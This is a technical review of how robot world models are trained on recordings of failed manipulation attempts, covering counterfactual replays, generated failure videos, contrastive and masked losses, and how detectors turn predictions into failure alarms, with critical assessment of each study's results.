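Xu and colleagues mainly compare against a copy of Cosmos Policy that they fine-tuned for the same number of steps on the official data alone. On 484 failed and 1,196 successful test replays, training on counterfactual replays reduced optimism from 79.6% to 30.2% and increased the value gap from 0.003 to 0.282. On the same test, as mentioned earlier, AUROC rose from 0.495 to 0.743 and the false-positive rate rose from 31.0% to 38.0%.

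The 30.2% figure comes from the best of four training runs. The other three gave 37.6%, 40.9% and 43.0%, and the average of all four is 37.9%. Even the worst run is far below the baseline, but someone repeating the experiment should expect optimism nearer 40% than 30%.

The improvement is also very uneven across the six alterations.

| Alteration | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, with replays | False positives, baseline | False positives, with replays |
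|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach overshoot | 0.88 | 0.87 | 14.6% | 19.0% |
| Carry slip | 0.68 | 0.70 | 27.6% | 29.5% |
| Contact oscillation | 0.52 | 0.51 | 34.5% | 37.9% |
| Weak grip | 0.45 | 0.86 | 43.7% | 44.3% |
| Premature release | 0.57 | 0.78 | 42.1% | 42.9% |
| Wrist tilt | 0.41 | 0.72 | 35.0% | 68.4% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from weak grips, premature releases and tilted wrists, also the three most common failures in the training replays (56, 67 and 57 of the 242). But the model learned nothing measurable from the 32 contact oscillation failures, possibly because the consequences of a wobble at contact depend on small details that are hard to see.

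Wrist tilt also explains most of the extra false alarms. The model flags more successful replays, up from about 371 to 455, and 59 of the additional 84 are harmless tilts. It has become better at ranking dangerous tilts above harmless ones, but it now gives low values to tilts in general. A separate threshold for tilted wrists might remove many of these alarms, though a robot at work would first have to detect that its wrist was tilted by mistake.

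A model could get a better overall AUROC just by recognising the type of alteration and how often that type fails. To check for this, Xu and colleagues compared failures with successes under the same type and severity of alteration. Across 21 such groups, the average AUROC rose from 0.537 to 0.714, so the model learned something about which particular attempts would fail. Results were less consistent on other tasks and on types of alteration left out of training.

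### A cup on a real arm

Xu and colleagues repeated the procedure on a Franka Research 3 arm that picks up a cup and puts it down elsewhere, this time using Ctrl-World as the model. They made 140 altered replays of 40 scripted demonstrations, using four types of error, and 107 of the replays failed. They trained one model on 90 of the failures, 24 altered replays that succeeded and 31 unaltered successes. They trained the baseline for the same number of steps on only the 31 unaltered successes.

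They tested the models in two rounds, each with 15 failing action sequences from demonstrations held out of training. By the distance measure described earlier, the baseline wrongly predicted success in 27 of the 30 cases, and the model trained on failures did so in 10. In the blind human ratings of the first round, none of the 15 videos from the model trained on failures counted as a success, compared with 8 before that training. The raters also judged all five of its videos of successful actions to be successes, so the model wasn't predicting failure every time.

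This is good evidence that failures collected on a real arm can correct a video model for the same task. It's less clear what the model learned. Weak grips, slips and premature releases failed every time on this arm at the severities tested, and only tilted wrists succeeded. In the second round's data, all ten wrist tilts succeeded and all 30 other alterations failed. A model could therefore do well by learning which types of alteration cause failure, without learning how weak a grip has to be before the cup falls. On LIBERO-Goal, comparing outcomes within each type addresses this problem, but that comparison isn't possible here.

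The amount of data differed too, with 145 distinct recordings against 31. Adding the 24 harmless wrist tilts to the baseline's data left its first-round score at 15 of 15, so more variety of that kind wasn't enough. In simulation, the same approach changed Ctrl-World much less. Its optimistic predictions fell from 8 to 6 of 10 held-out failures, which could easily be chance.

### Counterfactual failures against policy failures

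Each policy failure is harder to collect, but a model might still learn more from it. Xu and colleagues compared the two sources on LIBERO-Goal using 140 failures from each, with the same number per task. They repeated each set to make 242 training records, then added the same 580 successful replays and the same official data. They trained one model on each mixture for 7,500 steps. The table shows how these two models, and a third trained for as long on official data alone, performed on the 484 test failures and the corresponding successful actions.

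| Failures added | Optimism | Mean value, failing actions | Mean value, successful actions | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| 140 policy failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| 140 counterfactual failures | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Training on policy failures reduced the model's optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but it lowered the values of successful actions almost as much as those of failing ones. Training on counterfactual failures mostly lowered the values of failing actions, and the resulting gap between the values of successful and failing actions was about nine times as large.

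The matched-pair argument is one possible explanation. A counterfactual failure shares its history with a success up to the intervention, so the model has to use the later actions to tell them apart. Only 69 of the 140 policy failures have a recorded success from the same task and starting position, and no pair has exactly the same first action. The two recordings can then diverge further, and the model can use many other differences between them to fit the outcomes.

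But the comparison doesn't show that policy failures are useless. The test failures are all counterfactual replays, and only one of the models trained on failures of that kind. Nobody tested either model on new policy failures, which could reverse the result. The two sources also differ in the types of failure, their timing and the situations they cover, so shared history may not be the main reason for the gap.

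Even the finding about this particular test rests on one reported model per source. The sources differ in optimism by 20 percentage points, but the four full-length runs with counterfactual data, which differed slightly in training time, varied by nearly 13. So the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. An engineer who wants to predict how a deployed policy will fail should still keep that policy's failures, at least to test on.

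### Labelling every altered replay a failure

Assuming that a robot with altered actions fails saves the time of executing hundreds of replays, but it can produce many wrong labels. MiraBench makes this assumption when testing world models. Xu and colleagues tried it in training by labelling all of their altered replays as failures, including the 580 that succeeded, so about 71% of the 822 added labels were wrong.

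On the test replays, optimism was 57.9%, compared with 30.2% when the labels were correct, and the value gap was 0.103 instead of 0.282. The model could still distinguish successes from failures to some extent, perhaps because the official data contained correctly labelled successes.

On the failures in the training data, however, the model trained on wrong labels had lower optimism than the model trained on correct labels, at 10.3% compared with 16.9%. This was because it gave low values to nearly everything, including actions that succeed, which averaged only 0.147. Measuring only optimism, and only on training data, would therefore have led to choosing the model with wrong labels.

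Assuming that every altered replay fails mislabels the ones that succeed. On the Franka arm, 33 of the 140 altered replays succeeded, so this assumption would have made about 24% of their labels wrong. Larger alterations would reduce this error, but they would also remove the near misses that help a model learn the boundary between success and failure.

### Generating failures with a video model

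A video model can generate new failure videos without a robot having to execute the failures. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) does this by transferring the robot's motion from a recorded failure into a different scene.

They first fine-tune Cosmos3-Nano, a pre-trained world model, on recordings of a robot's successes and failures. The model learns to predict video from motion and motion from video. An automatic labelling system based on vision-language models then finds where in the recordings something goes wrong.

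Each new video combines the faulty motion from a failed recording, the donor, with the scene from a successful one, the host. For example, the gripper in the donor recording might open too early and drop a can, while the robot in the host recording carries a bottle towards a box. The method inserts the early opening into the robot's motion in the host recording. The world model then generates the next 3.2 seconds of video from the host's first image and this new motion. If this works as intended, the video shows the bottle falling on the table.

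The generated video may also show a different failure or no failure at all, so the labelling system labels what the video shows. People review the clips and remove unusable ones, but nobody executes the new motion on a robot.

The main test used a two-armed robot that picks up a reel of electronic components, passes it from one arm to the other and places it on a stack. From 66 real training recordings, 29 of them failures, Santhosh and colleagues generated 108 candidate clips and selected 75 that showed a failure. They trained a video-based failure detector with and without these clips and tested both versions on 74 new real recordings, 36 of them failures.

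When trained with the generated clips as well as real data, the detector caught 33 of the 36 failures, up from 28. Its average precision, which summarises the share of its alarms that are correct across thresholds, rose from 0.41 to 0.51. It raised no alarms in the 41 recordings without a failure, whereas the detector trained only on real data raised alarms in 5 of them.

These results are encouraging but preliminary. Santhosh and colleagues trained two versions of the detector on real data alone, with different ratios of failure to non-failure examples. One caught 21 failures and the other 28. Changing the ratio made a larger difference than adding the generated clips to the better version. They also corrected some test labels and excluded some recordings after looking at false alarms, so the false-alarm counts may be lower than they would be in a fresh test.

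A second test used three tasks from ViFailback and two sizes of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. Accuracy improved in five of the six combinations of task and model. On a task with a drawer and a can, the smaller model went from 84.4% to 97.0%. On a task that involved placing a vial and a test tube in a rack, the smaller model stayed at 58.5%, and the larger model improved only from 49.6% to 54.1%. Success on this task depends on precise placement, which may be harder both to generate correctly and to judge from video.

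### When the generator favours success

Generating failures with a world model can be circular, because world models often turn failures into successes. Suppose a transferred motion would drop a reel, but the world model shows the reel staying in the gripper. The labelling system will label the clip a success because the video shows one, even though the motion would actually fail.

The risk is considerable if the generator has learned mainly from successes. After Xu and colleagues adapted Ctrl-World to their cup scene using successful demonstrations, its predictions looked like successes on the distance measure for 65 of 71 verified failures. That measure overstates the number of false successes, but human raters also found many in a smaller sample. FailureGen's generator was trained on both successes and failures, which should reduce the problem, but Santhosh and colleagues don't report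 how often its predicted outcomes match real ones.

Some bias may remain, judging by their selection figures. Of the 108 candidates, 33 did not end up among the failure clips. Across all their generation runs for this robot, they removed 9.8% of clips as unusable, a rate that would account for about 11 of the 33. Many of the other 22 or so probably showed the robot succeeding. Some of those successes may be correct, since a motion that misses one reel can pick up another in a slightly different place.

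The mix of failures also suggests that the generator tends to complete grasps. The training recordings included 10 missed pickups and 8 dropped handovers, but the selected clips show 18 missed pickups and 30 drops. Alternatively, missed pickups may be harder to transfer to a new scene. The final detector did not flag three failures, all of them missed pickups.

A detector that takes only video as input can learn from a false success without harm, because the label matches the images, though it gets fewer examples of the failures that the generator depicts poorly. A world model trained on the same clip would learn that the faulty motion works, which is the error the new data should correct. Keeping only clips that show failures removes these false successes, but it also removes the cases where the generator most needs correcting. FailureGen's experiments trained only detectors, so they don't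 show whether generated failures would improve a world model. Running even 20 or 30 of the transferred motions on the real robot would give a first estimate of how often the generator is wrong.

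## Training a world model on failures

An engineer with recordings of failures has to decide how to train on them. The engineer can include them from the start of training or add them after the model has learned from other video. The model can learn from the recordings alone or also from labels that mark each attempt as a success or a failure. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, can weight all parts of a video equally or give more weight to the parts that decide the outcome. The engineer also has to choose how many failures to mix with the successes.

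### Failures as ordinary recordings

The simplest method is to add failures to the training data and change nothing else. *WorldLine* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 200 hours of missed grasps, slips, collisions and unfinished tasks. It processes these recordings the same way as the successes and gives the model no outcome labels. A model that generates video can learn without labels because the recorded frames already show the outcome, such as a cup still on the table after a missed grasp.

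WorldLine starts from the pre-trained Cosmos3-Nano and first trains on more than 10,000 hours of robot video without the robot's actions. It then trains on more than 2,000 hours of recordings with actions. Failures appear only in this second stage, where they make up at most about a tenth of the data.

The main loss is flow matching, which many video generators use. Training mixes a compressed recording $z$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_\sigma = (1-\sigma)z + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The model $v_\theta$ sees this mixture and the conditions $c$, which are the first images and the robot's actions, and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the recording:

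$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \left\| v_\theta(z_\sigma, \sigma, c) - (\epsilon - z) \right\|^2$$

The model generates a video by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in steps. Its training loss does not depend on whether the robot succeeded, so if a recording shows the robot missing a cup, the model lowers its loss by predicting the miss.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a version on successes only, and the table compares the two. Robot overlap is the area that the predicted and recorded robots share, divided by the area that either covers. For the last two rows, a policy proposed 32 action sequences in the RoboTwin simulator, the world model generated a video of each, and a vision-language model chose which sequence to execute.

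| Measure | With failures | Successes only |
|---|---|---|
| Robot overlap, AgiBotWorld recordings | 0.562 | 0.472 |
| Robot overlap, DROID recordings | 0.274 | 0.257 |
| Task success, π0.5 policy | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Task success, LingBot-VLA policy | 62.4% | 51.6% |

Training the world model on failures made almost no difference to the choice among π0.5's proposals, but it made a large difference to the choice among LingBot-VLA's. The versions trained with and without failures were given the same proposals, so the difference comes from how well the proposals could be ranked using each version's videos. The effect may be larger for LingBot-VLA because it fails more often without this selection step (about 59% of the time, against 41% for π0.5), which leaves more bad proposals to reject.

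The overlap scores are weaker evidence about failures. They measure only the robot, so a model could score perfectly while showing the gripper holding a cup that it had actually missed. The AgiBotWorld comparison also pools successful and failed recordings, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement was on failures.

### Pushing similar successes and failures apart

Training without outcome labels does not specifically teach a model to represent a one-centimetre gap between the gripper and the cup. Liu and colleagues train WorldGuide, a latent model, from random weights and use outcome labels to make it more sensitive to such differences.

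Its first stage needs no labels. The loss is the absolute difference between what the predictor $g$ forecasts from the current image $s_t$ and the planned actions $a$, and the lists of numbers that the encoder $\phi$ produces from the real future images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \left\| g(\phi(s_t), a) - \phi(s_{\text{future}}) \right\|_1 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

The encoder could make the first term zero by giving every image the same list. The second term, a regulariser, prevents this by pushing the lists to spread out.

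Liu and colleagues collect some failures by disturbing the robot or the objects in a simulator, which mostly produces obvious errors such as knocked-over objects. They collect others by running policies saved partway through training, which often fail at a critical moment after doing nearly everything right. Besides the LIBERO and SimplerEnv data mentioned earlier, they use 6,600 successes and 5,610 failures from RoboTwin, and 300 successes and 60 failures from a real robot. The share of failures ranges from 11% on SimplerEnv to 50% on LIBERO, but they don't vary it to find out which share works best.

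The second stage starts from these weights and pairs successes with failures. A vision-language model marks the moment when each failure begins, and people check a random sample of the marks. For a given moment in a success, the method searches failures of the same task that began at nearly the same step (within 4 steps on LIBERO) and picks the one whose encoded images are most similar to those of the success. For example, a gripper about to close around a cup might be paired with one about to close beside it.

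These pairs are less closely matched than the ones from counterfactual replay, since the two attempts don't have to share a starting position or any actions. However, collecting them doesn't require replaying a demonstration.

A contrastive loss then pushes the two predicted futures apart. If $d_i$ is the distance between the predictions in pair $i$, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of pairs, the loss is

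$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} \max(0,\; 0.7 - d_i).$$

This is a hinge loss with a margin of 0.7. If the predictions for the good and bad grasps are 0.3 apart, the pair's loss is 0.4. The full objective is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + 0.11\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$, so this adds 0.044 if it is the only pair. If training increases the distance to 0.5, the pair's loss falls to 0.2. It reaches zero at 0.7 and stays there at larger distances. The prediction loss still applies, which discourages the model from separating the pair by predicting futures that never happened.

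The distance gives extra weight to the frames that the predictor attends to most and to the numbers that a learned filter selects. It measures only how far apart two predictions are, so identifying which one is the failure requires a separate classifier or a comparison with a known success.

To see what the second stage changed, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's predictions and tested it on held-out attempts. The data came from 109 failed and 100 successful attempts on LIBERO, none of which the world model had trained on. The table gives the AUROC for short windows of each attempt.

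| Part of the attempt | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Shortly before the failure | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| After the failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The improvement is largest just before the failure, which is where the method selects its pairs. The model got no better at separating the outcomes early on, when a warning would leave the most time to react. Stage 2 also added 10,000 training steps, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained for the same number of extra steps on stage 1 alone, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

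The effect on finished policies is smaller. Liu and colleagues used versions of the world model to guide policy training, with these success rates:

| World model used in policy training | RoboTwin | LIBERO | SimplerEnv, Google robot | SimplerEnv, WidowX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 96.5% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Stage 1, successes only | 82.4% | 97.5% | 69.6% | 63.0% |
| Stage 1, successes and failures | 83.0% | 97.8% | 70.7% | 63.4% |
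| Stages 1 and 2 | 85.7% | 98.4% | 72.0% | 64.8% |

Adding failures to the prediction stage raised the success rate by only 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points, while the contrastive stage raised it by 0.6 to 2.7 points. On three of the four benchmarks, adding failures helped less than the earlier step of introducing a world model trained on successes.

The choice of pairs matters much more. When Liu and colleagues paired each success with a random failure of the same task, the success rate fell to 78.3% on RoboTwin and 95.5% on LIBERO, lower than with no world model. In a random pair, the cup may be in a different place or the robot may be at a different stage of the task, so the model can push the predictions apart without learning anything about the grasp. Choosing randomly among failures with matching timing raised the rates to 84.7% and 98.0%, so most of the benefit comes from comparing the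 same stage of the task.

### Exact positions from simulated grasps

Zhao and colleagues post-train released video models using information from a simulator about how objects moved, which a label of success or failure doesn't describe. Their Reforge dataset has 62,125 simulated trajectories with 96 objects, almost all made by altering successful grasps. They changed the gripper's position in 51,964 trajectories, its rotation in 5,720 and when it closed in 4,356.

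Only 13,577 of the trajectories (22%) are related to failure. Zhao and colleagues train the model on segments of about a second each, 45% of which are related to failure, so failures are about twice as common in training as in the full dataset.

The full method, WorldReforge, adds two losses to flow matching. The first, Interaction Alignment, deals with how little of the image a cup fills. Suppose the cup covers 2% of the frame, the squared error there is 1, and the rest of the frame is perfect. The average error over the frame is only 0.02, so the model has little to gain from fixing the cup. Interaction Alignment averages over the cup's region alone:

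$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IA}} = \frac{\sum_p M_p\, e_p}{\sum_p M_p}$$

Here $e_p$ is the squared error at position $p$ in the compressed video, and $M_p$ is the share of that position that lies inside the region. In the example, this loss is 1 instead of 0.02. The region is a box around the object, with a two-pixel margin, in each of two outside camera views. It includes the point of contact when the gripper touches the object, but the method doesn't mark contact separately.

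The second loss, Surface Correspondence, tracks up to 16 points on the object's surface in the view from the robot's wrist camera. For a point on the cup's handle, for example, the method compares the model's internal features at that point in the first frame with the features at each position in a later frame. It averages those positions, weighted by similarity, to estimate where the point has moved. The loss is the distance between this estimate and the point's true position in the simulator. Neither loss is needed after training, so the finished model runs no slower.

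Zhao and colleagues trained two copies of each model to separate the effect of the data from that of the losses. Both copies used the same data and budget, but one was trained with flow matching alone and the other with the extra losses. The table gives the average error in the object's position, in pixels.

| Model | Before | Reforge data | Reforge data and added losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 9.07 | 6.81 | 6.51 |
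| LingBot-VA | 9.60 | 7.12 | 7.12 |
| DreamDojo | 9.57 | 11.81 | 11.62 |

For Cosmos3 Nano, the data account for 2.26 pixels of the 2.56-pixel improvement, or 88%, and the extra losses account for the other 0.30. For LingBot-VA, the extra losses made no difference to the average. All of these runs used the same random seed, so it's hard to know how much of the 0.30-pixel difference would remain with a different seed.

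In smaller runs on Cosmos3 Nano, the Interaction Alignment loss alone reduced the error from 7.02 to 6.84, the Surface Correspondence loss alone reduced it to 6.81, and the two together reduced it to 6.59. When both losses were used but estimates from a video tracker replaced the simulator's surface points, the error was 6.87, slightly worse than with Interaction Alignment alone. Surface Correspondence thus seems to depend on exact positions, which recordings of real robots rarely include.

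DreamDojo's object error rose by 23%, to well above the 9.38 pixels from copying the first frame, while its gripper error fell from 9.54 to 7.62. The original model may have hardly moved anything, which would have kept its object error close to that of a still image. After training, it may have moved objects but often to the wrong place, and a cup that moves the wrong way scores worse than one that stays still. Another possible cause is that DreamDojo had to learn new action inputs that started at zero. Training on the same failures can thus help one model but make another's object predictions worse, even as its robot motion improves.

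Not all of the gain from the data comes from failures. On Cosmos3 Nano, training with the ordinary loss reduced object error by 34% on clips unrelated to failure, but by only 17% on failure-related clips. Training on this dataset also teaches the model what the simulator looks like and how the robot moves. A much smaller run, trained only on successful holding, still brought the error down to 7.70.

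A test on 100 pairs of executions gives better evidence that the model learned to use the actions. The executions in each pair start from the same image, and Zhao and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the difference between the two resulting videos. Before training, its error was 7.35 (in thousandths of a squared pixel value), worse than the 6.06 from predicting no difference. Training on the data reduced the error to 4.34, and adding the extra losses reduced it to 4.17.

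The gains are smaller on real video than in simulation. Zhao and colleagues measure similarity to the recording with PSNR, a score in decibels that rises as the squared pixel error falls. The full method raised Cosmos3 Nano's score by 3.86 decibels in simulation (roughly 59% less squared error), 1.04 on DROID's real recordings (roughly 21% less) and 0.68 on real failures (roughly 14% less).

PSNR covers the whole image, so even these gains don't show that the model predicts the objects better. The other two models had mixed results on real failures. DreamDojo's score barely changed. LingBot-VA's rose by 2.06 decibels, but the share of its videos without an obvious visual defect fell from 83% to 58%.

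### Predicting failed actions without imitating them

Training on failures creates an extra risk for joint models such as Cosmos Policy, which also choose the robot's actions and are often called world-action models. A recording of a missed grasp accurately shows what happens when the gripper closes beside the cup, but the robot should not imitate it. A network that learns both prediction and action from this recording may get better at predicting misses but also become more likely to miss.

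*FACT* (Peng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk with failure-aware masking. A mask switches off part of the loss for some of the data. In its simplest form, this kind of objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{future}} + m\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}},$$

where $m$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The missed grasp then still trains the network to predict that the cup stays on the table, but the network gets no credit for reproducing the action that missed it.

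Masking needs a label for each recording, and a single label can be too coarse. If a robot approaches the cup well and then drops it, masking the whole attempt throws away a good example of an approach. Masking only from the moment of failure would keep the approach, but someone would have to mark when the failure starts in each recording.

The mask also can't guarantee that adding failures won't harm control, because the two outputs still share weights. An engineer should therefore test a joint model's success rate after adding them. WorldGuide avoids this problem by keeping the policy separate. Its world model learns from failures, while the policy imitates only expert demonstrations.

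### Training on failures that nobody recorded

All of these methods need recordings of failures. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid the need for new failure recordings by checking whether a predicted video looks physically possible.

The world model is a video model first trained on 2,232 hours of robot recordings. Recorded motions are then altered by shifting or rotating the hand's final position and computing joint movements that lead smoothly to the new endpoint. A hand that originally reached a cup may now stop beside it. No robot executes the altered motion, so there is no real video of it to learn from. Instead, the world model generates several videos of the motion, and a separate reward model scores them.

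The reward model is a vision-language model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on 31,600 videos, mostly predictions from several world models. People had labelled these predictions for defects in the robot's body, in the objects and in the interaction between them. A cup that rises without being gripped is an interaction defect. On held-out videos, the model's interaction label matched the human one 83% of the time.

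The reward for each kind of defect is minus its estimated probability. Suppose the gripper misses the cup in two generated videos. In the first, the cup rises anyway, and the reward model estimates a 90% chance of an interaction defect. In the second, the cup stays put, and the estimate is 10%. The rewards are −0.9 and −0.1, with an average of −0.5, so the first video scores 0.4 below average and the second 0.4 above. Reinforcement learning rescales these differences and uses them to make the world model more likely to generate videos like the second. For unaltered motions, the world model also gets a reward for matching the real recording, which helps keep its predictions accurate.

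Three people rated predicted videos of 160 altered motions without knowing which model had made them. With this training, the number of videos that a majority judged to have interaction defects fell from 77 to 10, and the number with object defects fell from 51 to 5. The predicted gripper followed the commands about as closely as before. But another model, GE-Sim 2.0, had interaction defects in only 12 of its videos without this training.

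A video without defects can still show the wrong outcome. If the real gripper would miss the cup by a few millimetres, a video of a clean grasp may look natural and get a high reward. The reward model receives only the video, not the commanded actions, so it has no direct way to detect the error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reward plausible but incorrect interactions when something blocks the camera's view. The training should therefore work better against false successes that look impossible, such as a floating cup, than against near misses shown as successes.

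The results of a test with known outcomes are somewhat reassuring. Of 240 policy rollouts in RoboTwin, 144 failed. DreamTrue's videos wrongly showed success for 12 of those failures, compared with 26 for Ctrl-World. However, the test didn't include a version of DreamTrue from before reinforcement learning, and DreamTrue's first training stage had included RoboTwin recordings. DreamTrue may have shown fewer false successes because of that earlier training rather than reinforcement learning.

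### Requirements and controls

The recipes need different things from an engineer, and their main comparisons isolate different causes.

| Recipe | Needed besides ordinary successes | Main comparison | What the comparison leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldLine | Failure recordings with actions and camera positions | With failures or successes only | Whether data and compute were equal |
| WorldGuide, stage 1 | Failure recordings with actions | With failures or successes only | Whether the amount of data was equal |
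| WorldGuide, stage 2 | Outcome labels and the time each failure began | Before and after stage 2; several pairing rules | Effect of the extra training steps |
| WorldReforge, data | A simulator and altered grasps | Before and after training | Effect of failures as opposed to any data from the simulator |
| WorldReforge, losses | Exact object and surface positions | Same data and budget, with or without the losses | Variation between training runs |
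| DreamTrue | Tens of thousands of videos labelled for defects | Before and after reinforcement learning | Effect of the rewards as opposed to more training |

The comparison testing WorldReforge's added losses is the best controlled, but the effect is one of the smallest. The larger improvements are harder to attribute to training on failures. For instance, Zheng and colleagues mark only one of their reduced versions as matched for compute, and that version removes the action-free video rather than the failures.

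A fair test of whether failures help would replace them with an equal number of new successes from the same robot and tasks, then train for the same number of steps. Zhao and colleagues do this in their small data-mixture runs, which use 1,536 segments and 600 steps each. For WorldLine's 200 hours, the test would require collecting another 200 hours of successes just for the comparison, which may be why large projects rarely include it.

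## Turning predictions into failure warnings

Even when a world model correctly predicts a missed grasp, its output is a video or a list of numbers, not a signal to stop. A failure detector turns that output into a risk score and compares the score with a threshold to determine when to raise an alarm.

### A score, a threshold and a time to decide

Let $s_t$ be the risk score at time $t$ and $\delta_t$ the threshold, which may change during a rollout. The alarm goes off the first time $s_t \geq \delta_t$. Detectors usually compute a new score each time the policy proposes an action chunk, because that is the last chance to stop the chunk before the robot executes it.

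Frequent checks create many opportunities for false alarms. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one policy proposes about 49 chunks per rollout on LIBERO-Long. If the check on each chunk had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a successful rollout would have a 39% chance of at least one. On the BEHAVIOR-1K household tasks, where a successful rollout has about 427 chunks, a false alarm would be almost certain. The threshold therefore has to limit false alarms over a whole rollout, not just at each check.

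### Detectors that learn from failed rollouts

Zhang and colleagues built the detector Foresight on V-JEPA 2-AC. They keep the world model's pre-trained image encoder fixed and train a new action-conditioned predictor on rollouts from each benchmark. Before each chunk of actions, the encoder processes eight camera frames, and the predictor forecasts the latents that should follow if the robot executes the chunk. A small Transformer, a network that can relate each item in a sequence to earlier ones, then processes all the forecasts so far and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

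The predictor learns from failed rollouts as ordinary recordings, without labels, and the Transformer learns from one success or failure label per rollout. Since nobody marks when things went wrong, every moment of a failed rollout counts as a failure in training. If the robot picks up a toy lion properly and then drops a banana, the grasp of the lion gets the failure label too. These labels take little work to collect, but they also reward the detector for using any difference between failed and successful rollouts that is present from the start, such as which task the robot is doing.

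*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of label but no world model. It estimates the risk of failure from the list of numbers that a VLA's last layer produces while the VLA computes its next actions. One version is an LSTM, a network that reads the lists in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. The other, a simpler network called an MLP, scores each moment separately and adds up the scores, so its risk estimate can only rise. SAFE needs access to the policy's internals, whereas Foresight needs only the camera images and the proposed actions.

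On new rollouts of LIBERO's long tasks that it was trained on, the LSTM version reaches an AUROC of 0.70 for the policy OpenVLA, 0.77 for π0 and 0.93 for π0-FAST. On a real Franka arm, the MLP version reaches 0.87 and the LSTM 0.77. A much simpler method stores the policy's features from past rollouts and checks whether new ones are closer to those from successes or failures. Its average AUROC across four simulated settings is 0.81, compared with 0.82 for the LSTM. On familiar tasks, the policy's features therefore seem to contain most of the information needed to predict failure, and how a detector processes them matters less.

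Gu and colleagues also measured how early the alarms come. People watched the failed rollouts and marked when they would have stepped in. For π0 and π0-FAST, SAFE often raised the alarm before that point, and for π0-FAST on LIBERO it flagged 40% of the failures after only one timestep. The robot has hardly moved by then, so these alarms can't be responses to a mistake. They may instead reflect a scene that is hard for this policy, which would help someone decide whether to start the task but not which movement to stop. The human marks were also fairly late, because annotators waited a few seconds or a few attempts before marking a failure when a policy got stuck or kept missing a grasp.

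Zhang and colleagues report Foresight's computing time but not its average warning time. Computing one score takes about 184 milliseconds on an H200, a powerful data-centre processor, and the world model accounts for nearly all of that time. SAFE adds less than a millisecond, because the policy has already computed the features it uses. In the published examples, Foresight raises its alarm before the rollout ends, but that can still be long after the failure. For example, a robot that drops a book halfway through may carry on until the time limit.

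### Detectors that need no failures

A detector can also learn from successful rollouts alone and raise an alarm when something looks unusual. It could then catch a type of failure that nobody has recorded, but it may also flag a harmless change.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. A technician controlled the robot remotely, so the recorded actions are a person's rather than a policy's. A pre-trained encoder compresses images from the gripper cameras into latents. A small world model, trained only on successful runs, then predicts the next latents from recent images, joint readings and actions.

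The model predicts a mean and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each of the $N$ numbers in the next latent. Ward and colleagues derive two risk scores from these predictions:

$$s^{\text{unc}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j, \qquad s^{\text{err}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(\hat{z}_j - z_j)^2.$$

The uncertainty score $s^{\text{unc}}$ is available as soon as the model makes its prediction. The forecast error $s^{\text{err}}$ compares the predicted latent $\hat{z}$ with the real one $z$, so it can't be computed until the next images arrive.

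Ward and colleagues set the threshold using 7 successful runs and tested it on 7 others and on 9 failures, mostly dropped cables. Averaged over 32 random divisions of the successful runs, the uncertainty score caught 95.1% of the failures and raised no alarm on 87.9% of the successes. The forecast error caught 87.5% of the failures and raised no alarm on 88.3% of the successes. The best competing method caught 91.3% of the failures, with nearly 20 times as many trainable parameters. With only 9 failures, each one counts for 11 percentage points, so the uncertainty score's 3.8-point lead over that method amounts to about a third of a failure.

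In one recording, the uncertainty rose sharply while the grippers still held the cable, before the robot dropped it. This is encouraging, but it is a single example, and the experiments include no average warning time. The uncertainty also rose during grasp attempts that the operator abandoned, which were not failures. In a separate simulated task, pushing a T-shaped block, it rose both when the block changed colour and when its friction fell. Either change can make the input unfamiliar, though only friction affects how the block moves.

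An uncertainty score based on the predicted spread can be high because the input is unfamiliar or because the next moment is inherently hard to predict. The score doesn't separate this randomness from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing training data. Some safety filters use epistemic uncertainty to decide when to override a policy.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, do without both failures and a world model. Their first score measures how unusual the VLA's internal features are compared with the demonstrations used to fine-tune it. If $f_k$ is the list of features for the $k$-th action in a chunk, and $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the mean and covariance of those features over the demonstrations, the score is

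$$s^{\text{feat}} = \max_k\,(f_k-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}(f_k-\mu_k).$$

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, so a deviation counts for more in directions where the features vary little. The VLAs in this work generate actions from random noise, so Seligmann and colleagues use the same noise for every score. Otherwise the score would change even when the robot observed exactly the same scene.

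The other score measures whether the policy keeps changing its plan. Suppose a policy plans 50 actions, executes 25 and plans again. The last 25 actions of the old plan and the first 25 of the new one cover the same period. If the old plan takes the gripper to the left of the cup and the new plan takes it to the right, the score rises. The method divides the difference between the two plans by the size of the planned movement, since a centimetre matters more in a slow, precise motion. It also smooths the score over time, because a policy can reasonably change its plan once. The alarm goes off if either score exceeds its threshold.

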